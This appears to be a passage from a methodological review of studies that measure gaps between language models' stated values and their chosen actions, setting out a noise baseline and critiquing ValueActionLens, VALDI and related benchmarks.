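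### Comparing statements with other statements

Researchers could also avoid the formula and ask whether a model's statements disagree with its actions more than with each other. This is a fairer test of a value-action gap, because some disagreement would occur even if the model had no gap.

For a given value and scenario, let p be the share of prompts under which the model states disagreement, and q the share under which it chooses the disagreeing action. If the answers are independent, then:

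- Two stated answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p).
- Two actions differ with probability 2q(1 − q).
- A stated answer and an action differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives (p − q)². If p and q are both 0.2, all three probabilities are 32%, so about a third of the comparisons are mismatches even though there is no gap. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the probabilities are 32%, 48% and 56%. The first two average 40%, so the difference is 56% − 40% = 16%, which is (0.6 − 0.2)².

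Shen and colleagues report figures that allow a rough version of this test. For each model, they give the average share of the eight prompts that produced the most common answer. For GPT-4o-mini, this was 0.946 for statements and 0.914 for actions. If one of eight answers differs from the rest, it disagrees with the other seven, which is 7 of the 28 possible pairs. That is 25%, or twice the 12.5% of answers that were unusual. More even splits give a smaller multiple, so the share of disagreeing pairs can be at most double the share of unusual answers. This gives the following upper limits, in percent:

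| Model | Two statements | Two actions | Average of the two | Statement and action (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.4 | 21.4 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.8 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.6 | 19.4 | 13.0 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 17.8 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 16.3 |

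The observed mismatch exceeds the limit for six of the seven models and about equals it for DeepSeek-R1. The last column compares averages over eight prompts, which should be less noisy than the single prompts behind the other columns. Prompt noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch, but it could explain a substantial part of it, so a figure of 15% does not mean 15 percentage points of inconsistency between values and actions.

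A better version would compare averages. Researchers could compare the average of the four SVS-style prompts with that of the four PVQ-style prompts, do the same for two halves of the action prompts, and then compare the average of one half of the value prompts with that of one half of the action prompts. The same idea works for rankings. If two value questionnaires correlate at 0.74 and two independent sets of choices correlate at 0.60, a correlation of 0.20 between a questionnaire and a set of choices is a sign of a gap, but a correlation of 0.65 is not.

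Even with this test, a labeling error looks like a real gap, because the action has the same wrong label under every prompt and the error ends up in the excess. A general tendency to agree with statements has the same effect.

### Two other baselines

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, moved the test from multiple choice to written advice. Their framework, VALDI, has 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, the model first marks whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then writes the advice, and two other models identify the values in it.

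This baseline is even further from a global ranking. It records which values the model states that good advice should promote in one case, so a model could encourage tradition for a user planning a religious wedding without ranking tradition highly overall. The baseline is well suited to checking whether a model's advice follows its stated plan, because both concern the same problem.

Unlike Shen and colleagues, Rakshit and colleagues used a single prompt for the stated values. They first tested different versions on 50 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and found 92.3% agreement with three answer options and 84.9% with five, so most of the disagreement was about strength rather than direction. This is a reasonable argument for using one prompt, but they tested only one model, and any effect of the chosen wording remains in all the results.

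The scoring of the advice is a bigger concern. The judging models are told to leave out a value when in doubt, and the main measures count a missing value as neutral. If a model endorses encouraging benevolence, security and self-direction in advice, but its reply appeals only to security, the scoring counts two mismatches even though the reply doesn't contradict the model's stated values. This may be why benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o often endorsed, had alignment scores near chance. The judging models also agreed only fairly well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62), which adds noise to the advice scores.

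Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, started instead from a standard questionnaire, the 30-item MFQ. They compared models' answers with their judgements of 68 short vignettes, each about a violation of a particular moral foundation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument compared with people, but their answers on the two instruments contradicted each other, which Nunes and colleagues call hypocrisy.

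"Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?" compares models' answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) with their judgments of moral vignettes. "Hypocrite" is too strong a word for this evidence, because judging a vignette is still making a statement. The study compares abstract moral claims with concrete ones and doesn't test what a model does. The analysis also correlates repeated runs of the same model, which causes the same problem as computing Cronbach's alpha from repeated runs. Claude 2.1 gave identical MFQ answers every time, so there was no variation to correlate. Comparing how the two instruments rank the foundations would avoid this problem, though with only five foundations the comparison would be coarse.

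The answer format also affects the measured gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with the preferences they revealed in context. When models had to take a side in both, the correlation varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the stated questions raised it markedly by filtering out weak preferences. When models could also be neutral in context, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them, because too few choices were left to rank the values reliably. ValueActionLens forces a choice between two actions, while VALDI allows neutral answers both when models state their values and when they act, so their results aren't directly comparable.

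### Gaps that noise can't explain

Believers in the value-action gap can reply that noise is sometimes far too small to explain it. The best evidence comes from a January 2026 study by Huang and colleagues. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. For each of ten models, they compared how often the model chose each value with its centred PVQ-40 score for that value.

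The two measures correlated at only 0.32 on average, although both were very stable. The PVQ profiles hardly changed between English and Chinese (correlations of at least 0.95). The choice profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, which would be impossible if each model's choices contained much random noise. With reliabilities of about 0.95 and 0.99, measurement error would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.97.

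Poor labels don't seem to explain the gap either. Two experts asked to pick the action that matched a given value were right 91.3% of the time on a sample of 50 questions, and four of the models averaged 88.7% on the full set. So the questionnaire and the choices do seem to give different rankings of values.

This doesn't clearly show a failure to act on stated values. The average human choice profile correlated at 0.99 with that of the models, even though individual people differed enormously. One explanation is that, in most of these dilemmas, the actions written for some values are better advice. A person who doesn't care much about security might still recommend keeping an emergency fund. If so, the choice profile mostly reflects the scenarios, which would also explain why the human correlation between questionnaire and choices is only 0.41.

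*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people, points to a similar problem. It compared the qualities people said they wanted in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. On average, the match was near zero when those qualities were measured by features of the text, but positive when they were measured by how other participants perceived the responses. The apparent gap came partly from measures that didn't capture what the raters saw.

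VALDI compares advice produced in two ways against the same statements of a model's values, so noise in those statements can't easily explain a difference between the two. When the models reasoned in four steps before answering, alignment fell from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, with similar falls for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but rose from 0.477 to 0.498 for Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are small but statistically significant, so how a model arrives at its advice affects how well the advice matches its stated values.

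The mismatches in ValueActionLens are also too lopsided to be random. GPT-3.5-turbo acted 1,385 times in favour of values it had rejected and only 36 times against values it had endorsed. Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches were mostly the reverse, with 903 actions against values it had endorsed. But a response bias could produce either pattern. A model that readily agrees with named values will seem to act against them when it has to choose a specific action, and one that prefers positive-sounding actions will seem to act in favour of values it had rejected. Balancing the wording on both sides would help separate these biases from a conflict between values and actions.
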